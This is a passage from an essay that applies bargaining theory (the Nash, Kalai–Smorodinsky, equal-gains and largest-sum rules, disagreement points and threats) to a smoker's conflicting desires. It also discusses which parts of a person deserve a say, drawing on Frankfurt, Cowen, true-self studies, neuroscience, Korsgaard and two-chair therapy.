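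Now suppose the modeller measures pleasure in units half the size, so that every pleasure score doubles. Nothing about the smoker has changed, but two of the four rules change their answer. (The last column converts the results back to the old units.)

| Rule | Result from (0, 0) | Result after doubling the pleasure scores |
|---|---|---|
| Nash | (8, 6) | (8, 6) |
| Kalai–Smorodinsky | (6.67, 6.67) | (6.67, 6.67) |
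| Equal gains | (6.67, 6.67) | (8.57, 4.29) |
| Largest sum | (8, 6) | A tie between (8, 6), (0, 10) and every mixture of the two |

Each rule rests on a different axiom. Nash's is the independence of irrelevant alternatives. It implies that if the smoker learns she can't quit outright, she should still choose weekend smoking, provided the disagreement point stays the same. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt mention an old objection to this axiom, that what a party can reasonably aspire to may depend on the most it could have got. Treutlein (2023), in *Modeling evidential cooperation in large worlds*, reviews these rules for agents who have to cooperate without communicating, and prefers a different axiom that also leads to Nash's solution. Under this axiom, if some parties' payoffs are held fixed and the others renegotiate, they should arrive at the terms they already had.

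The axiom behind the Kalai–Smorodinsky rule says that a party should not end up worse off when a new option raises the most it could get, or leaves it the same, and doesn't change the most the other party could get. The Nash solution violates this. Suppose the smoker has not thought of weekend smoking, and her only compromise is to smoke every other evening, worth (6, 7). With (0, 0) as the disagreement point, the Nash solution selects that compromise. When she thinks of weekend smoking, the solution moves to (8, 6), so pleasure loses a unit even though she has only gained an option. Under the Kalai–Smorodinsky rule, both parts would gain, from 6.36 to 6.67. This is an advantage for extrapolating her volition, since a better-informed smoker will think of more options.

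The equal-gains rule, which Ehud Kalai defended in 1977, satisfies a stronger axiom, that a new option must never make either party worse off. Suppose a new tobacco raises pleasure's payoff from smoking freely from 10 to 20. Health's payoff then falls from 8 to 5.7 under the Nash solution and from 6.67 to 5.33 under Kalai–Smorodinsky, while equal gains raises both parties' payoffs to 7.27. But the equal-gains rule requires comparing the two parties' units, as the table shows. Treutlein argues that splitting gains equally makes sense only when the parties have something like money that is worth the same to each.

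The largest-sum rule follows from Harsanyi's theorem, which raised a problem for the donor with two cheques. Its central axiom is that the overall ranking must respect unanimity. The theorem doesn't determine the weights, though, and Treutlein points out that for any plan on the Pareto frontier we can find weights that give it the largest sum. He also objects to fixing the weights by putting everyone's utilities on a standard scale, because the resulting plan can leave a party worse off than no agreement would. In the smoker's case, weekend smoking has the largest sum, but pleasure gets 6 from it and 7 from her present habit.

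Treutlein prefers the Nash solution to Kalai–Smorodinsky partly because of how they treat parties with identical goals. If two of three parties want the same thing, the Kalai–Smorodinsky rule gives them no more than it would give one, which he thinks is wrong because there are two of them. Within one person, this feature looks like a strength, because describing a wish twice doesn't give the person a second wish. If a modeller splits the smoker's pleasure into two sub-agents with identical preferences, the Nash solution moves from (8, 6) to (6.67, 6.67), while the Kalai–Smorodinsky result stays the same.

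### A rule that needs only rankings

These rules all require numbers for the strength of each part's preferences. De Clippel and Eliaz (2012), in *Reason-based choice*, propose a rule for bargaining within a person that uses only rankings and has no disagreement point. Each part gives an option one point for every available option it considers worse. An option's score is the lower of the two parts' totals, and the person chooses the option with the highest score.

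With no mixtures, health gives quitting 2 points, weekend smoking 1 and free smoking 0, and pleasure gives them 0, 1 and 2. The scores are therefore 0, 1 and 0, and weekend smoking wins. Weekend smoking also wins if each part names its favourite, then its two favourites, and so on until some option appears on both lists.

De Clippel and Eliaz designed the rule to explain two well-known patterns in people's choices, the compromise effect and the attraction effect. Suppose two flats cost the same, but one is closer to work and the other is near better schools. In a typical experiment, people divide about equally between two such options. In the compromise effect, the experimenter adds a more extreme third option that puts one of the original two in the middle, and most people then choose the middle one. In the attraction effect, the third option is worse in every respect than one of the original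 two but not the other. Hardly anyone chooses the third option, but most people now choose the one that is better than it in every respect.

The rule produces both effects in the smoker. If her only options are smoking at weekends and smoking freely, each part prefers a different plan, both plans score 0, and they tie. Adding quitting as a third option puts weekend smoking in the middle and raises its score to 1, so it wins.

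The attraction effect appears if she is choosing between quitting and weekend smoking, which also tie, and then gains the option of smoking stale cigarettes at weekends, worth (7, 5). Both parts rank this below ordinary weekend smoking, but pleasure still ranks it above quitting. Weekend smoking now gets 1 point from health and 2 from pleasure, so its score is 1, while quitting still scores 0. If the added option is instead quitting with a medicine that makes her feel sick, worth (9, −1), quitting without it wins for the same reason.

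This is quite plausible as a prediction. De Clippel and Eliaz cite a 1989 study by Itamar Simonson in which the same group of people showed both effects to about the same degree. They also derive conditions that a person's choices must satisfy if she follows the rule, so an observer could find out if she isn't following it. If she is, the observer can work out most of both rankings, but not which ranking belongs to which part.

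The rule is hard to accept as advice. A friend who wanted the smoker to quit could get that answer by mentioning the sickening medicine, and a tobacco company could get the opposite answer by mentioning stale cigarettes. Neither plan gives her a reason to change her mind about the other two. De Clippel and Eliaz present the axioms that produce the two effects as descriptive, and chose them because they match what most participants in the experiments did.

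Ignoring the strength of preferences can also lead the rule to select a plan that is worse for both parts than a coin toss. Suppose the only plan between quitting and smoking freely were worth 1 to each part. Both parts would rank it second, so the rule would select it, although each part would expect 5 from a coin toss between the extremes.

### Where the bargaining should start

If advice requires more than rankings, the friend must return to rules that mostly need a disagreement point. The smoker's present habit is an obvious candidate, since it will continue if nothing changes. Some theory also supports this choice. Treutlein describes a standard model in which impatient parties take turns making offers, and the outcome approaches the Nash solution as the risk that talks will collapse approaches zero. The smoker keeps smoking while she makes up her mind, so a prediction of where she will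 end up should probably use her present habit as the disagreement point.

A fair bargain should not start from the present habit, which favours pleasure because pleasure has been winning, something health never agreed to. Suppose a second woman has the same preferences but already smokes mostly at weekends, though haphazardly, so that her habit is worth (7, 5). The Nash solution starting from her habit is (8, 6), while the first woman's is (3.5, 8.25). If the friend treated these results as what the women want, she would have to say that they want different things because one has been luckier or more disciplined.

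Using a commitment as the disagreement point has a similar fault, because it favours whichever part acts first. If the smoker locks up her cigarettes at breakfast, health gets 9.5. But if she had bought ten cartons the evening before and made her friend promise not to interfere, the disagreement point would have been (0, 9) and the Nash solution (1, 9.5). A commitment is useful for carrying out a plan, but it isn't evidence that the plan is fair.

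The coin toss doesn't depend on who has been winning or who acted first, which makes it the most even-handed of the four. It is even-handed only because the coin is fair, however. A lottery that gave health's favourite an 80% chance would put the disagreement point at (8, 2) and the solution at (8.67, 4). Desires, unlike moral theories, have no credences to set the odds, and equal odds depend on the modeller's having counted exactly two desires. (Giving each part ownership of a share of her time or money raises the same problem.)

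Taking each part's worst result as the disagreement point requires no weights and doesn't use her history, but the answer then depends on which plans are listed. In the example of Abdullah's grant applications, including a project that was never a serious contender changed which of the others won.

The remedy there was to look for the worst results only on the Pareto frontier, but extreme plans can be on the frontier too. A retreat with a punishing regime might be slightly better for her health than quitting at home but utterly miserable, worth (10.5, −30). No other plan is as good for her health, so the retreat is on the frontier. The worst result for pleasure is now −30, which gives quitting a product of 10 × 30 = 300 and weekend smoking 8 × 36 = 288, so she should quit merely because the retreat exists. To prevent this, the friend would have to decide which plans are too extreme to matter,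 which she could hardly do without some idea of what a reasonable result would be.

### Threats

Nash originally considered only cases in which neither party can affect the other's well-being without its consent. Bill can refuse to trade his book, but he can't damage Jack's pen. But the smoker's two parts share a body, so whichever is in control always affects the other.

Nash (1953), in *Two-Person Cooperative Games*, extended his theory to parties who can threaten each other. Kohlberg and Neyman (2017), in *Cooperative Strategic Games*, describe the procedure in two stages. First, each party declares what it will do if negotiations fail, and these declarations together determine the disagreement point. Then the parties choose an efficient outcome and share the gains fairly. Each party therefore chooses its threat by considering how it will affect the bargain that follows.

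Suppose pleasure threatens that without a deal, the smoker will smoke until she is ill, which would be worth (−4, 5) instead of the (1, 7) of her present habit. Carrying out the threat would hurt pleasure too, but making it moves the Nash solution from (3.5, 8.25) to (3, 8.5), so pleasure gains. On this part of the frontier, each unit pleasure gains takes 2 units from health. A threat therefore helps pleasure if carrying it out would lower health's payoff by more than twice as much as pleasure's. Here it would lower health's by 5 and pleasure's by 2.

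Threats can make a party worse off than it would be if nobody had bargained. In one of Treutlein's examples, two players get 3 each if both act only in their own interest. The second player can threaten an action that would lower its own payoff to 2 and the first player's to −3. With those payoffs as the disagreement point, the Nash solution gives the first player 2.5 and the second 4.75.

Kohlberg and Neyman measure what a position is worth to someone who can inflict losses on others, and they do not present such results as just. One of their main applications is corruption, where the rule can estimate the size of a bribe. If a large number of people can produce nothing without an official's approval, the official's position is worth about a quarter of everything they produce. If withholding approval without good reason would expose the official to a penalty worth half the lost output, the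 figure falls to about a sixteenth. Because the rule gives more to those who can inflict losses, it is a poor guide to what a craving deserves.

One axiom of Nash's threat theory is that losing an option never helps a player. This is compatible with Schelling's example of a house buyer who did better after limiting his own options. The buyer gained because he could commit himself and the seller could not, whereas in Nash's theory both players can already commit themselves to any threat. A craving presumably can't commit itself to making the smoker ill if she refuses it. Once she had refused, it would have no reason to carry out the threat, and nothing would force it to.

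In *A Dynamic Reinterpretation of Nash Bargaining With Endogenous Threats*, Abreu and Pearce (2015) find that enforcing threats is much less of a problem when the parties meet repeatedly and can sign contracts. The smoker's parts meet every evening, but nobody can enforce a contract between them.

Other theorists have tried to make threats unprofitable. *Less Threat-Dependent Bargaining Solutions??*, an online essay, starts from a solution in which each side tries to maximise its own payoff minus the other's, so a loss to the other counts as much as an equal gain to itself. A natural requirement for a better rule is that giving one party a new way to destroy the other's payoff should not change the result. Under such a rule, the smoker's ability to make herself ill would not get pleasure a better deal. Theorists have found candidates for games in which the players can pay each other, but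 these rules give several solutions in some games, and it is not clear that they resist every kind of conditional threat. For larger groups, Treutlein suggests a disagreement point in which outsiders can make whatever deals are good for themselves but cannot act out of spite.

The friend can handle the smoker's case more simply by distinguishing a threat from a forecast. If strict abstinence tends to end in a binge, she should take that into account when she estimates how well quitting would work. The risk of a binge lowers the value of that plan, but it doesn't entitle pleasure to better terms under the others.

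### Does fairness apply within one person?

Suppose the friend settles on the Nash solution, with the coin toss as the disagreement point, and tells the smoker that the part of her that enjoys smoking is entitled to 6.25 units. The smoker might reasonably ask who would be wronged if that part got only 4. If two people were bargaining, it would be the one who got less, because that person would have to live with the loss. But when the smoker gives up some pleasure for her health, the same person loses the pleasure and gets the health.

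The philosopher John Rawls complained that utilitarianism treats a society as if it were one person, for whom a gain in one place makes up for a loss in another. This is a serious objection to maximising a sum across different people, but it has much less force within a single person. The largest-sum rule may therefore be the most natural one for the smoker.

This method still requires comparing units of health and pleasure, but only roughly. Suppose a unit of pleasure is worth *r* units of health. Quitting is then worth 10, weekend smoking 8 + 6*r*, and smoking freely 10*r*. Weekend smoking has the largest total whenever *r* is between 1/3 and 2. The smoker may not know the exact rate but still be confident that it lies in that range. If so, the friend can recommend weekend smoking without choosing a disagreement point. The method fails when the plausible rates fall both inside and outside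 that range, and it would not have helped Schelling, who could find no rate between the Ahab in agony and the Ahab who survives.

The reply to Rawls also assumes that the same subject bears the losses and enjoys the gains. This is plausible when a woman feels a craving and a fear at the same moment, but less plausible for Schelling's patient, who suffers at night and has forgotten it by midday. The more the parts of a person resemble people with separate experiences, the more reason there is to ask whether the bargain is fair to each of them.

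Even if the smoker's parts can't be wronged, the friend has a reason to be impartial between them. She may dislike the smell of smoke, or want company when she smokes herself, and adopting a rule before she sees the payoffs would limit how much her own wishes affect the result. This justifies following some even-handed procedure. It doesn't show that the parts have a right to equal treatment, since a judge can draw lots to decide which case to hear first without thinking that the cases have rights.

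Stability might be a better standard than fairness for someone who has to live by the plan. In Treutlein's work on groups, a solution is stable if no subgroup could do better by breaking away. Solutions that look fair can fail this test. In one of his examples, the Nash solution gives three players 4.33, 4.33 and 5.67. The first two could get 5 each by cooperating only with each other, because the third contributes little that they value. For the smoker, the nearest equivalent to breaking away is lighting a cigarette despite the plan.

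Suppose that if the weekend plan fails, she returns at once to her present habit. On average, health then gets 1 plus 7 times the probability that the plan lasts. The lenient terms in the third row of the table give health a certain 3.5, if she can keep to them. So if the weekend plan has less than about a 36% chance of lasting, the lenient terms are better even for her health. A sensible friend would take this into account, but stability can't be the whole standard, because a miser's rules or a heavy smoker's habit may also be stable.

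The other possible standard is whether the whole person endorses the plan. The friend could describe a range of plans to the smoker at breakfast and again at nine in the evening, and keep those she accepts both times. Suppose that at breakfast she accepts any plan worth at least 6 to her health, and in the evening any plan worth at least 6 to pleasure. She then accepts every plan on the frontier from (8, 6) to (6, 7) both times. If the friend wants a single plan, she can use (6, 6) as the disagreement point, and the Nash solution gives (7, 6.5). The advantage of this disagreement point over the earlier ones is that it comes from what the smoker herself refuses to accept.

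She may not report her limits honestly. If she knows how the friend will use her answers, she has a reason, both at breakfast and in the evening, to ask for more than she would settle for. The friend could reduce this temptation by asking about particular plans over several weeks, without telling her how the answers will be combined.

There may also be no plan that the smoker accepts both at breakfast and in the evening. If at breakfast she insists on at least 9 for health, pleasure can get at most 3, and she will turn that down in the evening. A modeller could still choose a disagreement point and compute a Nash solution, but the smoker would reject the resulting plan at one time or the other. Yudkowsky allowed that "nothing" might be the right answer to what humanity wants, and the friend may have to accept the same answer about the smoker's cigarettes.

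## Which parts of a person deserve a say

In making plans for the smoker, her friend has assumed two parts, one that cares about health and one that enjoys smoking. But the smoker may also take pride in keeping promises, dislike being nagged, and look forward to ten minutes outside with her colleagues. The general framework in Embrey's review of dual-self models allows any number of selves. Cowen (1991), in *Self-Constraint Versus Self-Liberation*, calls his own two-self model a considerable oversimplification, because most people have more than two conflicting impulses. The friend has to decide which of these impulses take part before she can apply any bargaining rule.

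### One craving or two

An earlier example split the smoker's craving into a desire for nicotine and a desire to have something to do with her hands. Both favoured smoking, so a modeller could avoid counting the craving twice by merging desires that rank all the options alike. But suppose she hears of a harmless nicotine gum that fully satisfies the desire for nicotine and leaves her hands idle. The two desires now rank her options differently, so this rule doesn't merge them.

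The modeller could still list a single craving that the gum half satisfies. Let *s* be the share of evenings on which she smokes, and suppose she chews gum on the others. Health then gets 1 − *s*, the desire for nicotine gets 1 whatever she does, and the desire to occupy her hands gets *s*. A single craving gets the average of the last two, (1 + *s*)/2. With a disagreement point of zero for every part, the Nash solution depends heavily on the list:

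| How the modeller lists the craving | Product to maximise | Evenings on which she smokes |
|---|---|---|
| One craving | (1 − *s*) × (1 + *s*)/2 | None |
| Two desires that share one weight | (1 − *s*) × √*s* | A third |
| Two desires with a full weight each | (1 − *s*) × *s* | Half |

The two desires conflict over the gum, much as Garrabrant's five wishes to play differed on when to play, so they aren't equivalent to a single craving even though they share one weight.

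Under the first row's assumption, nicotine makes up for idle hands, so gum every evening is as good for the craving as smoking on half the evenings. In the other two rows, no amount of nicotine makes up for idle hands. The friend could ask the smoker which assumption is true, and treat two wishes as one part if the smoker would trade one for the other at a steady rate.

This test is sensible, but it poses a problem for the bargaining approach. If the smoker can also trade her health against her pleasure at a steady rate, her desires for the two also count as a single part, and the friend can use that rate to find the best plan. Bargaining is then needed only for wishes she can't compare. She might be able to compare more of them if she reasoned better, so extrapolating her volition could change the number of bargainers as well as their preferences.

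### Disowning a desire

The smoker might herself shorten the list of parts that deserve a say by disowning her craving. The philosopher Harry Frankfurt made this idea famous in 1971 with the example of an unwilling addict, who wants a drug but also wants not to act on that desire. In a passage quoted in Pomona College course notes, Frankfurt wrote that such an addict can meaningfully describe what drives him as "a force other than his own". He contrasted the addict with a "wanton", who has conflicting desires but doesn't care which one he acts on.

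In *Taking Ourselves Seriously. Getting It Right*, Frankfurt (2005) denies that a desire by itself gives anyone a reason to act. The person still has to settle whether to identify with it. If he does, the desire gets some place among his priorities, however low. If he dissociates himself from it, it gets none, and Frankfurt describes such desires as "outlawed and disenfranchised". In his example, a father suddenly feels a desire to kill the son he loves. Frankfurt thinks the father has no reason to shoot, whereas some philosophers would say he has a weak reason that stronger ones outweigh. Even an irresistible desire would not give him a reason, because it would rule him like a tyrant, without legitimate authority.

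The case shows why a bargaining model needs a test for excluding sub-agents. If the urge to kill were a sub-agent with 1% of the weight, the Nash solution could give it a 1% chance of getting its way, just as it gave a moral theory with 1% credence. A smaller weight would reduce that chance, but the modeller would have to leave the urge out to eliminate it.

Frankfurt's test works well for the father, who wholeheartedly rejects the desire. The smoker disowns her craving at breakfast, but some evenings she accepts it and is more inclined to disown her resolutions. Frankfurt treats acceptance as normal, and says that people sometimes accept a desire only out of weary resignation. A smoker who is merely tired of fighting her craving may therefore have accepted it again. MIT OpenCourseWare's notes on his later work point out that he says a decision is what makes a desire an outlaw, but doesn't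 analyse what such a decision consists of. The smoker has decided against cigarettes many times, and the friend would need to know whether any of those decisions was of the right kind.

A desire can reveal something about a person even if she disowns it. Frankfurt compares strange impulses to bodily spasms, which may be symptoms of a hidden condition. If the smoker craves cigarettes most when she is lonely, her friend has learned something about what she wants, whether or not the craving itself should count in her decision.

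### The case for the impulsive self

Cowen worries that people disown too much of themselves. He divides a person into a rule-oriented self, which tries to impose regular habits, and an impulsive self, which favours spontaneity. He complains that other theorists usually let only the rule-oriented self plan ahead. The sociologist Robert Merton studied a radio appeal for American war bonds during the Second World War and found that some listeners telephoned at once to commit themselves before they had second thoughts, and so bound themselves to act on an impulse.

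Cowen thinks impulses can also act strategically in other ways. A man who plans to avoid drinking by camping in the mountains may accept a job that keeps him on call at weekends. A smoker who always sits in the non-smoking section may choose stronger cigarettes when she leaves the restaurant. A dieter may tell herself there is little point in starting because she is sure to binge on the last day. This needn't be self-deception, since she may be right. If impulses can plan too, the planner's foresight is not enough to give it authority over them.

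His example of excessive self-control is Immanuel Kant. On his daily walk, Kant took care not to sweat or breathe through his mouth. He ordered his servant to wake him at five every morning and never let him sleep later, however much he pleaded. This put the servant in much the same position as the smoker's friend. According to the biographer, Kant's anxious regularity eventually left no room for spontaneity.

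Cowen treats such overdiscipline as a kind of pollution, in which one self harms the other without taking full account of the harm. He offers no formula for weighing the two selves' interests, but thinks the right one is unlikely to give the impulsive self no weight. Whitman (2006), in *Against the New Paternalism*, makes a related complaint about economists who want governments to correct the harm people do to their later selves. He draws on the economist Ronald Coase, who pointed out that a factory and its neighbours can each harm the other, because protecting the neighbours harms the factory. Stopping the smoker likewise protects her later self at her present self's expense, and Whitman thinks these economists take sides without justification. He also says they ignore the possibility that the person will strike her own bargain.

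Cowen relies on argument and anecdote, as he says, and his anecdotes can support more than one conclusion. Nearly 80% of people in North Yemen regularly chewed qat, a mildly stimulating leaf, and fewer than half of the heavy users were dissatisfied with the habit or wanted to stop. Cowen takes this as evidence that people can choose an addiction deliberately. But those who cut down were mostly from the small middle class and wanted the money for consumer goods, so the others might have been less content if there had been more for them to buy.

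He and Frankfurt are partly answering different questions. Kant might have disowned his wish to stay in bed so completely that it gave him no reason to stay, and still have been happier if he had sometimes stayed. A friend who wanted to extrapolate Kant's volition would have to ask whether Kant would still have disowned the wish if he had understood what he was giving up for his regime.

### Whose idea of the true self

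Schelling thought most bystanders have no trouble choosing a side in everyday cases. Read (2006) takes up that choice in *Which side are you on?*, an article on the ethics of self-command. The psychologist Paul Bloom also takes it up in *First Person Plural* (2008), where he asks whether someone is always better off when a "Good Self" wins. In 2014, he and his colleagues George Newman and Joshua Knobe published experiments on how observers decide which self is the real one.

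In the first experiment, 130 people read about someone whose behaviour had changed for the better or the worse, and judged whether the change reflected his "true self", the deepest part of his being, or only a "surface self" learned from others. They were more likely to see the true self in changes for the better. The second experiment, with 201 people, used changes that liberals and conservatives would judge differently. Each group tended to see the true self emerging when the person moved towards the group's values. In a third experiment, the preference for the good side held whether that side was a belief or a feeling.

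Lee and Feldman (2025), in *Revisiting the link between true-self and morality*, repeated the first two experiments with 803 Americans. When someone had stopped being an alcoholic, 65% said that this came from his true self. When someone had become one, only 35% did. On a nine-point scale, changes for the better scored 6.8 on average and changes for the worse 5.2. The pattern was not universal, since more people saw the true self in a boss who had changed for the worse (59%) than in one who had changed for the better (44%). But the political result was much stronger than in the original experiment:

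| Participants | True-self rating of changes towards liberal values | True-self rating of changes towards conservative values |
|---|---|---|
| Liberals | 6.1 | 4.9 |
| Conservatives | 5.6 | 6.6 |

Knobe (2024), in *Second-Order Desires Are Not What Matters*, uses these findings to challenge the usual explanation of the unwilling addict. Sandra craves heroin and wishes she didn't, and most people think the craving is not part of her true self. In a second version, heroin disgusts her, but she wishes it didn't because all her friends use it. She rejects the disgust just as she rejected the craving, yet people tend to see the disgust as part of her true self. In a third version, she keeps reading late into the night about one subject, although on reflection she thinks she should study another. Neither subject is better, and most people see the urge to keep reading as part of her true self.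 Knobe is explaining how people make these judgments, so Frankfurt could still be right about which desires have authority. But most people's judgment about the addict is poor evidence for his theory.

Judging by these experiments, a friend who thinks smoking is foolish will probably see the resolute woman at breakfast as the real one. A friend who thinks people fuss too much about their health may see the real woman in the evening. Both could sincerely believe they had discovered something about the smoker when they had mostly consulted their own values. Asking more people wouldn't help if they all shared those values. The smoker may be a biased judge too, since Lee and Feldman's participants rated their own true selves 83 out of 100 for goodness and the average person's 72.

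The friend could test her judgment by imagining a case without cigarettes, such as a woman who plans every morning to spend the evening on one harmless hobby but every evening prefers another. If the friend is no longer sure that the morning self is the real one, her confidence about the smoker probably came from her opinion of smoking.

Someone might answer that the observers are right and the true self is the part that seeks the good. *The True Self. Critique, Nature, and Method* points out that identifying the true self with a person's ethical self doesn't make it merely subjective, because it may be possible to judge values objectively. That would give the friend a legitimate standard, but she would then be finding out what is good for the smoker to want, whereas extrapolated volition was supposed to depend on what the smoker herself would want.

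### Looking for the parts in the brain

Brain imaging might provide a way to list a person's parts that doesn't depend on anyone's values. In 2004 Samuel McClure and colleagues, including Laibson, scanned people as they chose between a smaller gift certificate soon and a larger one later. Several regions associated with emotion and reward were more active when one of the certificates was available that day. Parts of the lateral prefrontal and parietal cortex were active whatever the delay, and relatively more active when people chose to wait. The researchers concluded that two systems were at work, resembling a doer and a planner.

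Joseph Kable and Paul Glimcher challenged this conclusion in 2007. Their participants chose between $20 immediately and a larger sum after a delay of up to six months. From these choices, Kable and Glimcher calculated how much each person valued each delayed sum. Activity in the supposedly impatient regions rose and fell with that value, even when the money was months away. In the earlier study, these regions may therefore have been more active for same-day certificates simply because people valued those certificates more.

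Later experiments fit neither the view that two rival selves compete nor the view that a single measure of value determines every choice. In 2009 Todd Hare and colleagues scanned dieters who were choosing between foods, and found a region whose activity tracked how much each dieter valued a food. That activity reflected both health and taste in dieters who controlled themselves, but only taste in the others. In 2010 Bernd Figner and colleagues used magnetic pulses to briefly disrupt the left lateral prefrontal cortex. People then chose immediate rewards more often, although their ratings of how attractive the rewards were did not change. So self-control seems to involve some process beyond valuation, but that process need not have preferences of its own.

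Benhabib and Bisin (2004), in *Modelling Internal Commitment Mechanisms and Self-Control*, model self-control without dividing the person into selves. They start from a laboratory task in which people see the word "green" in red ink and must name the ink's colour. People read the word automatically, and they need to keep the goal in mind to override that response. In their model of saving, temptation also triggers an automatic response, which the saver overrides if the loss from giving in is greater than the effort of paying attention, measured in the same units. If the loss is 3 and the effort is 2, she keeps to her plan. If she is distracted and the effort rises to 4, she overspends.

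Benhabib and Bisin said this mechanism needs no "homunculus", or little person inside the head. They also acknowledged that nobody had yet used imaging to test their basic assumption that self-control over time works like control in such tasks. If they are right, no part of the saver has won when she overspends, and no part has interests that a bargain should protect.

Embrey writes that neuroscience widely supports the dual-self view, while Ainslie calls it questionable to assume that different brain centres have incompatible goals. The evidence for automatic and controlled processes is good, but it doesn't show that these processes are sub-agents. Even if the brain did contain two clearly separate systems, that would not settle which of them deserved a say, since the brain also has circuits for blinking and no one thinks those deserve one.

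### A rational agent inside the person

Economists who want to help people choose better often consider only one part of a person, the preferences she would have if she made no mistakes. Gerardo Infante, Guilhem Lecouteux and Robert Sugden criticised this approach in 2016. In their description, it treats a human being as a perfectly rational agent inside a psychological shell that distorts what the agent wants. The economist tries to remove the distortions and recover the agent's preferences. Infante and colleagues object that psychology gives no reason to believe in such an agent, or to expect consistent preferences to remain once the errors are gone. Thoma (2020), in *On the Possibility of an Anti-Paternalist Behavioural Welfare Economics*, calls Sugden's critique of this approach powerful.

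A cafeteria customer may take cake when the cake is at the front and fruit when the fruit is. She can see both dishes, knows what is in them and has miscalculated nothing, though an economist may call one of her choices a mistake. Perhaps whichever dish she sees first becomes more appealing. If so, correcting her errors would leave her preferences as they are, and anyone who called the fruit her true choice would be adding a judgment that health should decide. Whitman and Rizzo (2015), in *The Problematic Welfare Standards of Behavioral Paternalism*, argue that even if such inconsistency were irrational, it would not justify outsiders in picking one of the conflicting preferences as the true one.

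This is a serious problem for extrapolated volition. Yudkowsky's Fred asked for the wrong box, but he plainly wanted a diamond, whereas the customer may have no comparable wish behind her mistake.

Multiple-self models let each set of a person's preferences count. *Normative Economics and Paternalism* proposes that we understand paternalism as a way of weighing one person's selves against each other, which at least makes the value judgment visible. But these models usually still assume an inner rational agent, because the modeller gives each self complete and consistent preferences. The health-minded part of the smoker, for example, rated quitting at 10 and weekend smoking at 8, and it never hesitates or changes its mind about those numbers. Dividing the smoker in two therefore produces two inner rational agents instead of one.

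### When the winner is not the person

The philosopher Christine Korsgaard raises a different objection, that a person whose strongest part wins hasn't acted at all. In *Self-Constitution* (2009), she contrasts two models of inner conflict. In the combat model, reason and passion fight, and the person does what the winner demands. But if she is neither of the fighters, it is hard to see why the result is her doing and not just something that happened inside her. In the constitutional model, which Korsgaard takes from Plato, a person resembles a city, which acts when its citizens follow its procedures and not when one faction seizes the treasury.

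Korsgaard's character Jeremy sits down to study for an exam but is restless and goes for a walk. A book in a shop window draws him inside, and before he can find it, a friend invites him for a beer. The noisy bar gives him a headache, so he goes home for an aspirin. Nothing is wrong with any of these desires, but because he follows each one as it comes, without putting them in order, he carries out none of his projects.

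Many of the bargains in the earlier examples look like combat, because their terms depend on which part has been winning or can do more harm. One can reply to Korsgaard that how a settlement began matters less than whether the person comes to endorse it. Many political constitutions began as truces between factions. If the smoker considers the weekend plan and endorses it as her way of living, it could become her constitution.

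To test this reply, compare two women who both smoke only at weekends. The first does so because neither side of her has managed to win more than that. If her craving became a little stronger, she would start smoking on Thursdays as well. The second likes smoking at parties but doesn't want it to take over her life, and she thinks her plan is a reasonable compromise. When she smokes on a Thursday, she regards it as a lapse and goes back to the plan. The two may behave identically for years, but only the second has a plan that she can follow when one side of her becomes stronger. Korsgaard's objection applies to the first woman and has much less force against the second.

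Relying on a person's endorsement also raises the problem of which part of her does the endorsing. Kant presumably endorsed getting up at five. But someone who sits down to consider how she should live is already in a frame of mind that favors rules, so her rule-oriented self has an advantage when she chooses which rules to live by. Schelling noticed the same bias when he wrote about getting out of bed. The smoker's endorsement is more convincing if she gives it in the evening as well as at breakfast, and if she would be willing to reconsider it when her mood changes.

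She might also have been willing to endorse several other plans, such as smoking only on holiday. In that case, her endorsement would make the weekend plan hers only once she adopted it. Her friend could not have found it by extrapolation before then, because there would have been no single plan to find.

### Two chairs

Claims about what a person's parts want have come mostly from friends and modellers. Cowen mentions a school of insight therapists who think self-control often hides a conflict without resolving it. He takes an example from the legal scholar Robert Burt, in which someone stops scratching his face by keeping his hands busy and then develops an uncontrollable facial tic. These therapists would rather help the patient reconcile the impulse with the rest of his personality.

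In one Gestalt therapy technique, a client sits in one chair and speaks for one side of a conflict, then moves to a second chair and answers for the other. In 1982 the psychologists Greenberg and Webster studied 31 clients who had completed a six-week programme using it, each working on a difficult decision. They looked for three steps in the dialogue: one side criticises, the other says what it feels and wants, and then the critic softens. Clients who went through all three steps were less undecided and less anxious afterwards than those who didn't.

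This could mean that the dialogue resolves conflicts, but Greenberg and Webster compared only clients who had received it. Those who were already close to a decision may have found it easier to soften. In 1986, Clarke and Greenberg made a better comparison by assigning 48 people who faced a decision to two-chair dialogue, training in problem-solving or a waiting list. The dialogue reduced indecision more than either alternative, but with only about 16 people in each group, the size of the advantage is uncertain.

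Both studies measured whether people became less undecided, but that can happen because one side has given up. The definition of success also favours one side, because it requires the critic to soften. That would be the wrong test for a smoker whose inner critic was right about her lungs, though Cowen might welcome it. The method also can't settle how many parts she has, because the therapist provides two chairs.

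The same woman also speaks from both chairs, usually in one session and one mood, so she may not represent her evening craving very well in a therapist's office in the afternoon. Her friend could ask her to hold the dialogue twice, once at breakfast and once when the craving is strong, and compare what she says.

The smoker may learn more from what each side wants than from which side prevails. If she sits in the second chair and talks mostly about the ten minutes outside with her colleagues, the cigarette may have been the least important part of the break. She could take the break without smoking, and the part of her that worries about her health would have no objection.
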